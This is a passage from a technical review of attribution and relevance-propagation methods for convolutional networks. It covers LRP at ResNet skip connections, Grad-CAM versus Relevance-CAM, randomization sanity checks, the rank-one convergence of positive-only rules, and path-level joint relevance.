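With LRP, the researcher must also choose how to divide relevance at each addition. According to *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (2024), the standard procedure sends relevance back through the branch and the skip connection separately, then adds the results at the block's input. This procedure doesn't specify how much relevance each path should receive. Otsuki and colleagues compared three ways to divide a unit's relevance. The first divides it in proportion to the absolute values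 that the branch and skip connection contributed, the second divides it equally, and the third sends all of it through the branch if the skip connection passes its input on unchanged.

| Rule at each addition | Toy network, branch 1 | Toy network, branch 2 | Heat map score, ResNet-50 on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to absolute values | 2.67 | 1 | 0.545 |
| Equal halves | 2 | 2 | 0.517 |
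| Everything through the branch | 4 | 4 | 0.510 |

All three rules conserve the total, but they lead to different conclusions about which branch matters more, or whether the branches matter equally. The proportional rule matches conductance here because the skip connection and branch of block 1 grow in a fixed ratio, which isn't guaranteed in a real network.

The heat map score tests the shares of relevance that the pixels finally receive. To compute it, Otsuki and colleagues added pixels to a blank image in order of relevance and averaged the class probability over the steps. They then subtracted the average from removing pixels from the full image in the same order. The scores differ by only 0.035, so they are weak evidence about how to divide relevance between a branch and a skip connection. Rounding the heat map to eight levels, which doesn't involve the network, raised the score from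 0.376 to 0.510.

The proportional rule also hides opposing effects. If the skip connection contributes 5 and the branch −4, their sum is 1, and the rule gives them 0.56 and 0.44, so the branch appears to have supported the prediction when it opposed it. The basic rule would give 5 and −4. The counterexample by Bach and colleagues shows the same flaw in the proportional rule.

*Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) reports artifacts when the contributions of the branch and the skip connection differ greatly in size, and rescales the contributions before adding them. Rescaling may produce a cleaner heat map, but it removes the size difference needed to measure the branch's relevance. Any measurement of how much of a prediction passes through a ResNet's branches therefore depends on the propagation rule as well as the network.

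### Heat maps from intermediate layers

Class activation maps show where in the image a layer's evidence for a class lies. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, compute such a map in two steps. They average the gradient of the class logit over all positions in feature map Aₖ to get a weight αₖ, then combine the feature maps:

L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ)

For the last convolutional layer of a ResNet, the sum inside the ReLU is an exact attribution. The network averages each feature map and applies a linear classifier, so the gradient is the same at every position in a feature map, and the sum's values across all positions add up to the logit minus its bias. The ReLU then drops the negative values, so the final map no longer accounts for the whole prediction. Selvaraju and colleagues kept the ReLU because it helps locate objects. Without it, the localization error on ImageNet rose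 from 59.7% to 75.0%.

At earlier layers, the gradient varies from position to position, and averaging it can hide a channel's effect. If a channel's gradient is +1 on the left half of the image and −1 on the right, the channel's weight is zero, even though it affects the logit at every position. Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM maps of AlexNet and VGG-16 located objects less accurately the shallower the layer they were computed from. They attributed this to shallower layers having small receptive fields and responding to local features.

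Lee, Kim and colleagues, in *Relevance-CAM*, attribute the problem to the method instead, arguing that gradients become noisy as they pass back through many layers. Relevance-CAM keeps the same feature maps but weights each one by its total LRP relevance. To make the map more specific to one class, it starts by giving that class a relevance equal to its logit, z, and each of the other N − 1 classes a relevance of −z/(N − 1). These starting values sum to zero, so with a conserving rule, every layer's total relevance is also zero.

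Lee and colleagues compared the highlighted regions with boxes people had drawn around the objects in 2,000 ImageNet images. The table gives the overlap, which is the area the region and the box share divided by the total area they cover.

| Stage of ResNet-50 | Grad-CAM | Relevance-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

Both methods used the same feature maps, so Grad-CAM's poor results in early stages are largely due to its weights. A researcher who relied on Grad-CAM alone might conclude that the first stage has little to do with the object. In a second test, Lee and colleagues kept only the highlighted half of the pixels. For stage 2, the class probability fell by 75% with Grad-CAM and 39% with Relevance-CAM. Both methods did badly at the third pooling layer of VGG-16, where the probability fell by 85% and 72%, respectively.

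They conclude that even the first stage of ResNet-50 extracts class-specific information. They argue that the outline of the object must come from the feature maps, because LRP sets only one weight per channel. In a photograph of a zebra and an elephant, the first-stage maps for the two classes highlighted different animals.

But a filter for stripes would be enough to produce this result. LRP uses the later layers to determine which channels matter for this image, so it selects the stripe channel for "zebra" even though that channel could respond just as strongly to a striped shirt. Alain and Bengio's probes, which had to work across all images, still had an error of 88% after the first stage of a ResNet-50, although they used only each channel's average over the image. One of Lee and colleagues' own examples also suggests that early layers are less specific. For a magpie on a bar, the maps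 from stages 3 and 4 highlighted only the bird, while those from stages 1 and 2 included the bar.

Heat maps from different layers are hard to compare even when the same method produces them all. For a 224×224 image, the feature maps of a ResNet-50 shrink from 56×56 in the first stage to 7×7 in the last, and the software enlarges each map to the size of the image, so a late map looks smooth whatever the layer does. *ODAM* (2023) shows this in object detectors, where maps from higher layers were smoother and more concentrated for the same target. Receptive fields also grow with depth, so a bright spot in a late map can reflect evidence from a much larger area than it covers.

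The colors can also mislead, because programs usually scale each map to its own maximum. A layer with values of 0.1 and 0.2 then looks identical to one with values of 10 and 20. A bright area shows only that some positions contributed more than others, not that the layer contributed a lot. *Integrated feature analysis for deep learning interpretation and class activation maps* (2024) describes the same problem when comparing images. After scaling, a photograph of a cat could show more activation for "dog" than a correctly classified photograph of a dog.

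### How contributions change with depth in ResNet-50

In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues study how each layer distributes its contributions instead of comparing layer totals. Their method, CODEC, uses the hidden-unit form of Integrated Gradients with ten steps. For each of the 50,000 images, they computed every unit's contribution to the highest logit and summed the contributions within each channel. This took about four hours for all 16 blocks of a ResNet-50. They measured each block's output after the residual addition, where the units form a cut.

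They measured concentration with the Hoyer index. For n channels it is

(√n − S/Q) / (√n − 1)

where S is the sum of the absolute contributions and Q is the square root of the sum of their squares. Four channels that contribute 1 each have an index of 0. If two contribute 2 each and the others nothing, it is 0.59, and if one contributes all 4, it is 1. The total is 4 every time.

At every depth measured, contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than activations were, so many active channels had little effect on the prediction. For a typical image, the proportion of channels that accounted for most of the prediction was smaller in later blocks than in earlier ones.

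The contributions also became more varied from class to class. Melander and colleagues averaged them over the images of each class and counted how many principal components explained 95% of the variance. The number rose with depth and was higher for contributions than for activations. Part of the rise with depth may reflect the width of the layers, since the first stage has only 256 channels, and so at most 256 components, while the last has 2,048 channels.

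The signs of the channels' contributions also changed with depth. In early blocks, channels with large positive contributions at some positions usually had large negative contributions at others. This correlation weakened in later blocks, where channels tended more toward one sign. Melander and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that early channels respond to edges and textures, which are similar across neighbouring positions, and that the opposing contributions cancel out what the positions have in common. The mixed signs in early blocks are consistent with Grad-CAM's difficulties in early layers, since a single weight per channel cannot represent effects in both directions.

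To find channels that work together, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds each image's contributions from a few recurring patterns called modes. The modes accounted for 85% of the variance on average. In the intermediate blocks, they matched ImageNet classes better than modes learned from activations did, although the autoencoder was trained without class labels.

Melander and colleagues then removed the channels with the largest weights in a mode. For the class "black widow", removing 2% of the channels in a block greatly reduced accuracy on that class and hardly affected other classes. When they kept only the selected channels, the network could recognize little besides black widows. Across classes, they needed to remove fewer channels to disable a class when they chose the channels by contribution than when they chose them by activation. These results are good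 evidence that the contributions identify channels the network uses, but they do not compare the importance of whole blocks.

Ablation became markedly more selective between blocks 6 and 7. Melander and colleagues suggest that the network may represent meaning differently from block 7 onward. But if we number the blocks from 0 to 15, the third stage also begins at block 7, and the number of channels doubles from 512 to 1,024. Removing a given percentage of channels therefore removes twice as many from block 7 as from block 6, and each channel may have a narrower role. Using probes, Alain and Bengio found that the class became no easier to read at this boundary, so wider layers may explain the jump at least as well as a change in how the network represents meaning.

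## When backward relevance ignores later layers

The last layer of a classifier determines which class gets the highest score, so an explanation of the prediction should change when that layer changes. With some LRP rules, the explanation hardly changes. These rules conserve total relevance at every layer, yet produce nearly the same heat map for "cat" as for "dog".

### Randomizing weights from the top

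In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, one layer at a time from the last layer down, and recomputing the heat map after each step until the whole network is random. If the map stays the same, it cannot depend much on what the randomized layers had learned. This test measures the change in the explanation, rather than the damage to the predictions that re-randomization records when used as a layer measure.

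They ran the test on Inception-v3 in 17 steps and on smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but the Guided Backpropagation maps did not. Guided Backpropagation computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU on the way back. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) report in *When Explanations Lie* that a bug exaggerated this result for the early layers, but they also found that randomizing the last layer left the maps identical.

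With Integrated Gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of Inception-v3 had been randomized, and the ranking of pixels by absolute value stayed similar. But when the comparison included signs, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost immediately. Both methods multiply gradients by the pixel values, so a black background stays at zero and a bright digit stays visible, whatever the gradient. A map can therefore look convincing even when its signs no longer show which pixels count for or against the class.

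### Why positive-only rules lose the class

Sixt and colleagues found that LRP's positive-only rule fails the test too, and they explain why. Under this rule, each unit divides its relevance among the inputs that contributed positively to it. We can write these shares as a matrix Z with one column per unit and one row per input. Multiplying the relevance of one layer by Z gives the relevance of the layer before it, so passing relevance back through k layers means multiplying by

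C = Z₁Z₂…Zₖ

These matrices have no negative entries, and each column sums to 1. Each time another matrix extends the product, the new columns are therefore weighted averages of the previous product's columns, and this averaging brings the columns closer together.

Suppose each layer has two units and the same matrix, with rows (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7). We start once with all the relevance on the first unit, for "cat", and once with all of it on the second, for "dog".

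| Layers passed | Starting from (1, 0) | Starting from (0, 1) | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 1 | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.3, 0.7) | 0.72 |
| 2 | (0.58, 0.42) | (0.42, 0.58) | 0.95 |
| 5 | (0.505, 0.495) | (0.495, 0.505) | 0.9998 |

The cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Each layer multiplies the difference between the two results by 0.4, so only 1% of it is left after five layers. The total relevance stays at 1, so checking for conservation cannot reveal the problem.

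In the limit, all the columns of C point in the same direction, so C has rank one and can be written as cγᵀ, where c and γ are fixed vectors. For any starting relevance v, the result is Cv = c(γᵀv), where γᵀv is a single number. The later layers can therefore change the scale or sign of the map, but not its pattern. Rescaling the map for display removes the change of scale.

Sixt and colleagues prove that the columns of a product of infinitely many non-negative matrices become parallel if the matrices stay bounded in size and approach a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are orthogonal. For the positive-only rule, the conditions on the columns mean that every unit has at least one input with a positive contribution and that any two units share at least one such input. The identity matrix fails the second of these conditions. It leaves (1, 0) and (0, 1) unchanged, so they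 stay orthogonal. The proof follows the largest angle between any two columns of the product, which can never grow and must shrink to zero when the conditions hold.

Real networks have a finite number of layers, so the theorem doesn't establish how far they converge. In a simulation with random non-negative matrices shaped like VGG-16's layers, the columns of the product aligned to within the computer's rounding error after seven multiplications. Fully connected layers meet the theorem's conditions, but in a convolutional layer, units far apart take input from separate patches, so their columns are orthogonal. Relevance therefore converges first among the channels at each position, and across positions only as the receptive fields come to overlap.

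The argument does not apply to plain gradients or the basic LRP rule, because their matrices contain negative entries. Such matrices can keep perpendicular vectors perpendicular, though not all of them do. For example, the matrix with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0) rotates every vector by 90 degrees, so two perpendicular vectors stay perpendicular however many times we apply it.

### Measuring the convergence

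Sixt and colleagues tested a small CIFAR-10 network with four convolutional and two fully connected layers, a VGG-16 and a ResNet-50, using 200 images. They first compared the map for the correct class with the map for a randomly chosen class, using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch and equals 1 when they are identical. Some methods scored very close to 1, and the others between 0.4 and 0.8. For a photograph containing a Persian cat and a King Charles spaniel, the positive-only maps for the two animals differed by 0.000371 (in L1 norm, with both maps scaled to run from 0 to 1). The methods that scored close to 1 also gave similar maps after the researchers randomized VGG-16's later layers.

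Cosine similarity convergence, a new measure, replaces the relevance at a chosen layer with random numbers and passes them back through the network, without changing its weights. It repeats this with other random numbers and calculates the cosine similarity of the results at each earlier layer. The test used five random vectors per image and produced 1,000 sets of results. All the modified backward rules except DeepLIFT and the basic LRP rule reached at least 0.99. Even in the six-layer network, the median for the positive-only rule was above 0.999999.

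The alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1 also converged, although its matrices contain negative entries and the theorem doesn't cover it. With α = 5 and β = 4, convergence in VGG-16 was weaker, but the maps were noisier.

For convolutional layers, they computed the similarity separately at each position. A value near 1 therefore means that the way relevance is divided among channels no longer depends on the later layers, but the amount of relevance at each position still might. The cat and dog maps are better evidence that relevance maps converge across the whole image.

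Gibaru and Nyiri (2026) reported a similar result in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*. They compared several conserving rules on VGG-16, and for all except the basic one, the pixel ranking stayed almost the same when they switched to a second class. But the basic rule was the least stable. Random changes to the input with a standard deviation of 0.00001 altered its map by 1.5%, compared with 0.06% to 0.11% for the other rules.

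### How DeepLIFT avoids the problem

DeepLIFT explains how the output differs from the output for a reference input, such as a blurred copy of the image. For a ReLU, its Rescale rule replaces the slope with the change in output divided by the change in input. In the toy network, moving from the reference x = 0 to the input x = 1 raises the input to block 2's ReLU from −2 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, so the ratio is 1/3. Each unit of change in y₁ therefore contributes 1 through the skip connection and 1/3 through the branch, or 4/3 in total. Branch 1 adds 2 to y₁, so its share is 2 × 4/3 ≈ 2.67, and branch 2's share is 1. Conductance gave the same shares.

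DeepLIFT tracks positive and negative relevance separately, but negative relevance that passes back through a negative weight can become positive relevance for an earlier unit, and vice versa. When Sixt and colleagues removed this crossing, leaving two separate chains of matrices, DeepLIFT converged like the other methods. This is good evidence that the mixing of signs prevents this convergence. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also reports that DeepLIFT responds to weight randomization, as do the other methods tested that leave gradients unmodified. Passing this randomization test shows that a map depends on the later layers, but not that it divides relevance correctly.

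### Using different rules in different layers

Composite LRP uses the basic or epsilon rule in the fully connected layers near the output and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers. The basic and epsilon rules are signed and preserve the difference between classes in the layers where it arises. The alpha-beta rule avoids the noise that the basic rule produces in deep networks. Some versions also divide relevance equally among all the inputs of the first layer.

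*Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) measured how much of the positive relevance fell inside the box around the labelled object. It used VGG-16 on ImageNet and CaffeNet on Pascal VOC, whose photographs often contain objects of several classes. The table covers objects whose boxes take up at most a quarter of the image.

| Rule | CaffeNet, Pascal VOC | VGG-16, ImageNet |
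|---|---|---|
| Composite (α = 2, equal division in the first layer) | 30.7% | 39.7% |
| Basic | 23.6% | 23.6% |
| Alpha-beta with α = 2 | 20.5% | 33.2% |
| Positive-only | 16.3% | 30.6% |
| Same relevance for every pixel | 10.0% | 12.8% |

The Pascal VOC results matter more here because a map that highlights every object in a photograph scores badly on that dataset. The positive-only rule did worse there than the basic one. ImageNet photographs have a single labelled class, so a rule can score well on them by finding the main object without distinguishing classes. The score also assumes that the networks rely on the objects. Kohlbrenner and colleagues checked this by covering parts of the images, and covering the object lowered the logit more than covering the background did.

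*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a review of attribution methods, still described such combinations in 2026 as more faithful in practice than any single rule. These combinations only partly resolve the complaint that LRP maps ignore the class. Sixt and colleagues found that composite maps for VGG-16 changed after randomization mostly by becoming stronger in some regions and weaker in others. The details highlighted within a region stayed the same, because the convolutional layers still converged. ResNet-50 has only one fully connected layer, and the average pooling before it treats all positions alike. In that network, composite LRP did not prevent convergence even across the whole image.

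### Subtracting the other classes

Contrastive LRP, which predates the rank-one theorem, addresses the same complaint by changing the relevance at the output. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) reports that LRP maps for AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet highlighted the same foreground objects regardless of the chosen class. Contrastive LRP therefore subtracts a map for all the other classes from the map for the chosen class. Relevance-CAM follows this idea by giving all the other classes the same starting value.

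This gives the strongest competitor no more weight than any other class. With 1,000 classes, a dog standing next to the cat accounts for only 1/999 of what the method subtracts. Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019), in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, instead start from the gradient of the chosen class's probability with respect to each logit. If p is the probability of the chosen class and q that of another, the starting values are

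p(1 − p) for the chosen class and −pq for the other

If the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.6, "dog" 0.3 and the remaining classes 0.1 in total, the values are 0.24, −0.18 and −0.06. The "dog" class now accounts for three quarters of the subtraction.

To test the method on VGG-16, Iwana and colleagues covered a patch of up to 9×9 pixels around the most relevant point and measured the change in the class's probability. For the second most probable class, covering the patch found by their method lowered the probability more than covering the one found by contrastive LRP or by Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map. With ordinary LRP, covering the patch raised the probability, which suggests that the most relevant point lay on the object of the most probable class. For the correct class, Guided Grad-CAM did slightly better with patches of 5×5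 pixels or more. Their softmax-gradient maps were poor when the object filled the image or was only a minor part of it.

Both methods start from values that sum to zero. If the backward product had fully converged, all its columns would be identical, and these starting values would give a map of zeros. In the two-unit example, starting from (1, −1) gives about (0.01, −0.01) after five layers. Rescaling for display turns this back into (1, −1), which looks perfectly class-specific although it consists only of the 1% that had not yet converged.

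Sixt and colleagues therefore object that contrastive LRP does not prevent the convergence. The masking results suggest that the remainder still carries information about the class, at least in VGG-16. But because the remainder shrinks with every layer, it could become too small to use in a deeper network.

### Is randomization a fair test?

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) accept that an explanation should respond to the network's weights, but they object to ranking methods by how much their maps change when the weights are randomized. They compared methods on 1,000 ImageNet images by blurring the 30 regions that each method rated highest. Guided Backpropagation and several LRP variants found regions that mattered more to the prediction than plain gradients or Integrated Gradients did, even though they did worse in the randomization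 test.

Part of the explanation is that noisy maps do well in that test. SSIM depends on how strongly two maps vary together, so two unrelated noise patterns score close to the minimum. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so gradient maps can appear very sensitive to the weights.

Randomizing the later layers also leaves much of the network's behaviour unchanged. If the early layers do not respond to a patch of sky, no later layer can respond to it, so the patch should stay irrelevant. In a ResNet-34, randomizing one convolution in the last stage left the logits strongly correlated with their original values, because the skip connection still carried most of the signal. An accurate relevance map should therefore also stay similar.

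Large activations also tend to keep their influence when the weights are random. Binder and colleagues calculate that a group of small activations has at most about a 3% chance of outweighing a group of the same number of activations that are at least ten times as large.

These arguments weaken the case against any method whose maps merely change less than those of other methods. They do not apply to the near-identical maps for the cat and the dog or to the cosine similarity measure, because neither involves randomized weights. Binder and colleagues conclude that the randomization test can show whether an explanation changes at all, but cannot be used to rank the methods that pass.

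### Maps that resemble the input

The rank-one theorem also does not explain why Guided Backpropagation and a related method, RectGrad, are insensitive to later layers, because these methods do not multiply non-negative matrices. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) offers an explanation that covers both methods and positive-only LRP. All three drop negative terms during the backward pass, which makes the map align more closely with the input image.

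A ReLU unit without a bias is active only if its weights have a positive dot product with the input, so adding up the weights of active units tends to reproduce the input's direction. For example, let the input be (1, 0) and let three active units have weights (1, 0), (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). If the signals coming back to these units are 1, 1 and −1, the gradient is (1, 1.41), which is 55 degrees away from the input. Dropping the negative signal gives (1.71, 0.71), which is only 22.5 degrees away.

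Zheng and colleagues prove that, in a network with one hidden layer, the map approaches the input if there are enough units with random weights that are equally likely to point in any direction. For deeper networks, they argue that each layer's alignment improves the next one's, using a theorem that assumes the weight vectors have equal length and are at right angles to each other. VGG-16 nearly meets this assumption with random weights, but not after training. The trained network's maps resembled the input less, keeping the edges of a bird but losing the leaves behind it.

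They conclude that these maps show the input information a network uses rather than how much each pixel matters. This explains why the maps look sensible and survive randomization, and why covering the highlighted pixels harms the prediction, but it does not make the maps specific to a class. The word "uses" is also questionable, because a network with random weights produces an even closer copy of the photograph without having learned anything.

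They present two experiments as evidence against the earlier explanations. Setting most of the weights in VGG-16's later layers to zero changed the maps much more than randomizing the weights did. In their reading, the rank-one account predicts no change in either case. But zeroing most weights can leave units with no positive inputs, or pairs of units with no positive inputs in common. The theorem excludes both situations, so it may not apply to this result.

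In the other experiment, they passed relevance back from only the largest 10% of a layer's activations, then from only the smallest 10% of its positive activations. From the higher layers, both gave the same map. This result counts against Binder and colleagues' explanation based on large activations. But the rank-one theorem predicts it for the positive-only rule, since almost any starting relevance ends in the same pattern.

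## Tracing paths through several layers

A relevance score for each unit shows how much of the prediction passes through that unit, but not which later units carry it onward. Suppose a logit of 4 passes through units A and B in one layer and then through C and D in the next, and each of the four units has a share of 2. Many divisions among the paths fit these shares, including the following four:

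| Division | A to C | A to D | B to C | B to D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate chains | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Crossed chains | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Even mix | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Opposing paths | 5 | −3 | −3 | 5 |

Single-unit scores cannot distinguish these rows. They also hide the negative paths in the last row, because 5 and −3 add up to 2, just as 1 and 1 do. If the paths from A contributed 5 and −5, A would have a share of zero and look irrelevant, even though it strongly affects two later units.

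Opposing paths can be essential to what a unit detects. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car detector in the image classifier InceptionV1. Windows in the upper part of its view and wheels in the lower part excite it, and the same features in the opposite positions inhibit it.

### Small subnetworks that keep the prediction

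Early work on this problem looked for critical paths, small sets of units that can produce the prediction without the rest of the network. Yu, Qin and Chen (2018), in *Distilling Critical Paths in Convolutional Neural Networks*, extracted a critical path for each class from a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10. They scored each filter by multiplying its average activation on images of the class by the size of the class logit's gradient with respect to the filter's output. In each of the last six convolutional layers, they kept the 10% of filters with the highest scores, or 52 of 512. They kept the earlier layers whole because filters there respond to edges and colours that all classes share.

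Without any retraining, the reduced networks accepted on average 98.6% of images from their own class and 11.0% of images from other classes. Each network took up 11.4 MB instead of 59.0 MB. If all ten classes are equally common, nine tenths of the images belong to other classes, so even an 11.0% false acceptance rate would mean that about half of the accepted images are from the wrong class.

Yu and colleagues chose the filters in each layer separately, though they call the result a path. Six layers of 52 filters each contain about 20 billion possible chains, and the method does not measure the contribution of any of them.

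Other methods search for the whole subnetwork at once. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020) describes one that multiplies each channel by an adjustable number called a gate. For a given image, the method adjusts the gates until most are close to zero while the prediction stays the same. The channels whose gates are not close to zero form the critical path.

A subnetwork can preserve the full network's prediction but compute it differently, as Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021) show in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*. This can happen because removing one unit can activate another that was inactive. For example, suppose units A and B both output 1, unit C computes max(0, 2B), unit D computes max(0, 2A − 3B), and the logit is C + D. In the full network, C outputs 2 and D outputs 0. If B is removed by setting its output to 0, C outputs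 0 and D outputs 2, so the logit is still 2 but comes from a different unit.

| Units kept | C | D | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| B and C | 2 | removed | 2 |
| A and D | removed | 2 | 2 |

Both pairs reproduce the logit exactly, but the full network used only B and C. Unit D was off until the removal of B.

Khakzar and colleagues wrote a pruning algorithm to exploit this weakness. It repeatedly removes the least relevant active unit but never an inactive one. They applied it to VGG-16 on 1,000 ImageNet images and kept 10% of the units. About 69% of the kept units had been inactive in the full network. Since they designed the algorithm to fail, this figure shows how badly the criterion can go wrong rather than how it typically performs. When the gate method started with all gates at 1, about 8% of the units it kept had been inactive. Random starting values led to subnetworks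 that differed more from the set of originally active units.

Their alternative is to select units by their contribution to the output. One version uses activation times gradient, and the other applies Integrated Gradients to a layer's activations, with zero as the baseline. Both give inactive units a score of zero. To find out what the selected units respond to, Khakzar and colleagues generated images that maximized each subnetwork's output. For a photograph of figs, subnetworks selected by contribution produced recognizable figs with 2% of the units. Most of the pruned subnetworks produced something like noise, except for the one whose gates had started at 1.

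Khakzar and colleagues rank the units of all layers in a single list. They justify this by completeness, meaning that the second version's scores for a layer add up to the output minus the output with that layer set to zero. In a sequential network, however, these totals differ between layers only by constants that depend on the biases of later layers, so they are no more useful for ranking layers than the totals in the section on attribution.

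### More than one critical path

A subnetwork of active units may be one of several equally good ones. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, looked for the smallest set of feature maps that preserves a prediction. In a six-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, they found two equally good sets for the same picture of a deer, each with a different feature map that responded to the deer's head.

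Cao and colleagues wanted to compare the critical paths of ordinary images with those of adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes that make a network misclassify them. When two maps both respond to deer heads, the search can pick one for the first image and the other for the second, so the paths look different although the network is doing much the same thing. They therefore added a penalty for differences between the paths. The penalty makes arbitrary differences less likely, but the layer at which two paths separate then depends partly on the penalty's size.

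In *NeuCEPT*, Vu, Nguyen and Thai (2022) aimed to account for connections between layers by selecting units backward from the class score. In each layer, they wanted the smallest set of units that contains all of the layer's information about the units already chosen in the next layer. Finding this set takes too much computation in practice, so their algorithm instead looks for the units in each layer that are informative about the class score. They prove that these units belong to the set they originally wanted. However, the simplified search treats each layer separately again, so it can identify units on critical paths but not how those units connect.

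### Joint relevance

Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework*, extend LRP from single units to paths, which they call walks. When LRP passes relevance back from unit j to the previous layer, unit i receives some fraction of it, written R(i|j). Xiong and colleagues scale these fractions so that they add up to 1 for every unit j. The relevance of a path through units n₀, n₁, …, n_L, one from each layer, is the product of the fractions along it:

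R(n₀, n₁, …, n_L) = R(n₀|n₁) × R(n₁|n₂) × … × R(n_L₋₁|n_L) × R(n_L)

The last factor is the share of the output unit, which is 1 when the explanation concerns a single logit. As with probabilities, the relevance of a group of paths is the sum of their individual relevances (additivity), and the relevances of all paths sum to 1 (normalization). However, path relevances can be negative.

The framework requires every path to visit every layer, so Xiong and colleagues replace a skip connection with a chain of extra units that copy the signal from layer to layer. In the toy network at x = 1, block 1's skip connection outputs 1 and its branch outputs 2, while block 2's skip connection outputs 3 and its branch outputs 1. The basic LRP rule therefore sends 3/4 of the final relevance through block 2's skip connection and 1/4 through its branch. It then sends 1/3 of the relevance reaching block 1 through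 that block's skip connection and 2/3 through its branch.

| Path | Relevance | Share of the logit |
|---|---|---|
| Skips both blocks | 3/4 × 1/3 = 0.25 | 1 |
| Enters block 1 only | 3/4 × 2/3 = 0.50 | 2 |
| Enters block 2 only | 1/4 × 1/3 = 0.08 | 0.33 |
| Enters both blocks | 1/4 × 2/3 = 0.17 | 0.67 |

The joint relevance of several units is the sum over all paths that pass through all of them. For the two branches, this is 0.17, or 0.67 in logit units. Dividing the joint relevance by the relevance of one of the units gives the conditional relevance. Here, 25% of the 2.67 that passes through branch 1 continues through branch 2, and 67% of the 1 that passes through branch 2 came through branch 1. These percentages can't be calculated from the branch totals alone.

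However, if positive and negative paths through a unit cancel exactly, the unit's relevance is zero, and conditional relevance, which divides by it, is undefined. The definition then sets the conditional relevance to zero, even if the unit's joint relevance with a particular later unit is large.

### Calculating joint relevance without listing the paths

A ResNet with n blocks has 2ⁿ paths through its blocks, and far more through its individual units. *Generalizing Backpropagation for Gradient-Based Interpretability* (2023) notes that an earlier method for language models listed every path, so it could only be used on networks with very few paths.

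Xiong and colleagues compute joint relevance without such a list by using message passing, a standard technique for calculating probabilities in a chain of variables. The program passes relevance back one layer at a time, as in ordinary LRP. Whenever it reaches a layer from which the researcher has selected units, it sets the relevance of all other units in that layer to zero before continuing. The relevance that arrives at the selected units in the earliest such layer is the joint relevance.

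To trace the path through both branches of the toy network, the program starts with 4 at the output. The second skip connection receives 3 and the second branch receives 1. The program deletes the 3 and passes the 1 back to block 1, where the branch receives 0.67. This takes a single backward pass, however many paths the network has, but finding the most relevant combination of units requires repeating the calculation for each candidate.

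### Comparable units, identical layers

Normalization makes the relevance scores of units in different layers comparable. A unit with a score of 0.2 in the third layer accounts for twice as much of the prediction as a unit with a score of 0.1 in the tenth. This does not provide a way to rank whole layers, because the scores in every layer add up to 1.

Xiong and colleagues also describe an additive version that divides each path's relevance equally among its units, so that the scores of all units in the network add up to 1. This doesn't help rank layers either, because every path contains exactly one unit from each layer, so all layers receive the same total.

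An experiment with a recurrent network, which reads its inputs one after another, demonstrated the value of normalization. Only the input at step 80 of 100 determined the class, and it received the highest relevance when the fractions were normalized. Under an unnormalized rule, relevance grew as it was passed backward, and the earliest inputs received enormous scores. The comparison confirms that relevance needs to be conserved across layers, but common LRP rules already conserve it, at least approximately.

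### Tests on VGG-16

To check joint relevance, Xiong and colleagues removed sets of units separately and together. If f is the logit of the intact network and f₋A, f₋B and f₋AB are the logits without set A, without set B and without both, the joint contribution is

f − f₋A − f₋B + f₋AB

This measures the part of the output that depends on both sets. For the two branches of the toy network, it is 4 − 1 − 3 + 1 = 1. The joint relevance is lower, at 0.67, because removing branch 1 switches off all of branch 2's output, including the part that LRP credits to the first skip connection.

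The table shows how well four measures correlated with the joint contribution. The first two columns are for a small fully connected network trained on MNIST. Each triple consists of one pixel and two hidden units.

| Measure | MNIST, pairs of units | MNIST, triples | VGG-16, pairs of channels | VGG-16, pairs of clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint relevance | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Sum of the separate LRP scores | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
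| Drop in the logit without the whole set | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.34 |
| Sum of the activations | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.16 |

The VGG-16 results are averages over 100 ImageNet images. Xiong and colleagues looked at channels in the last two convolutional layers. In their examples, the pair of channels with the highest joint relevance responded to a bird's head or to the fins of whales, while the ordinary LRP map covered the animals more broadly. They also grouped positions with similar activations into eight clusters per layer and paired clusters from the first and last of VGG's five convolutional blocks. In a picture with two goldfish, the strongest pairs separated the upper fish from the lower one.

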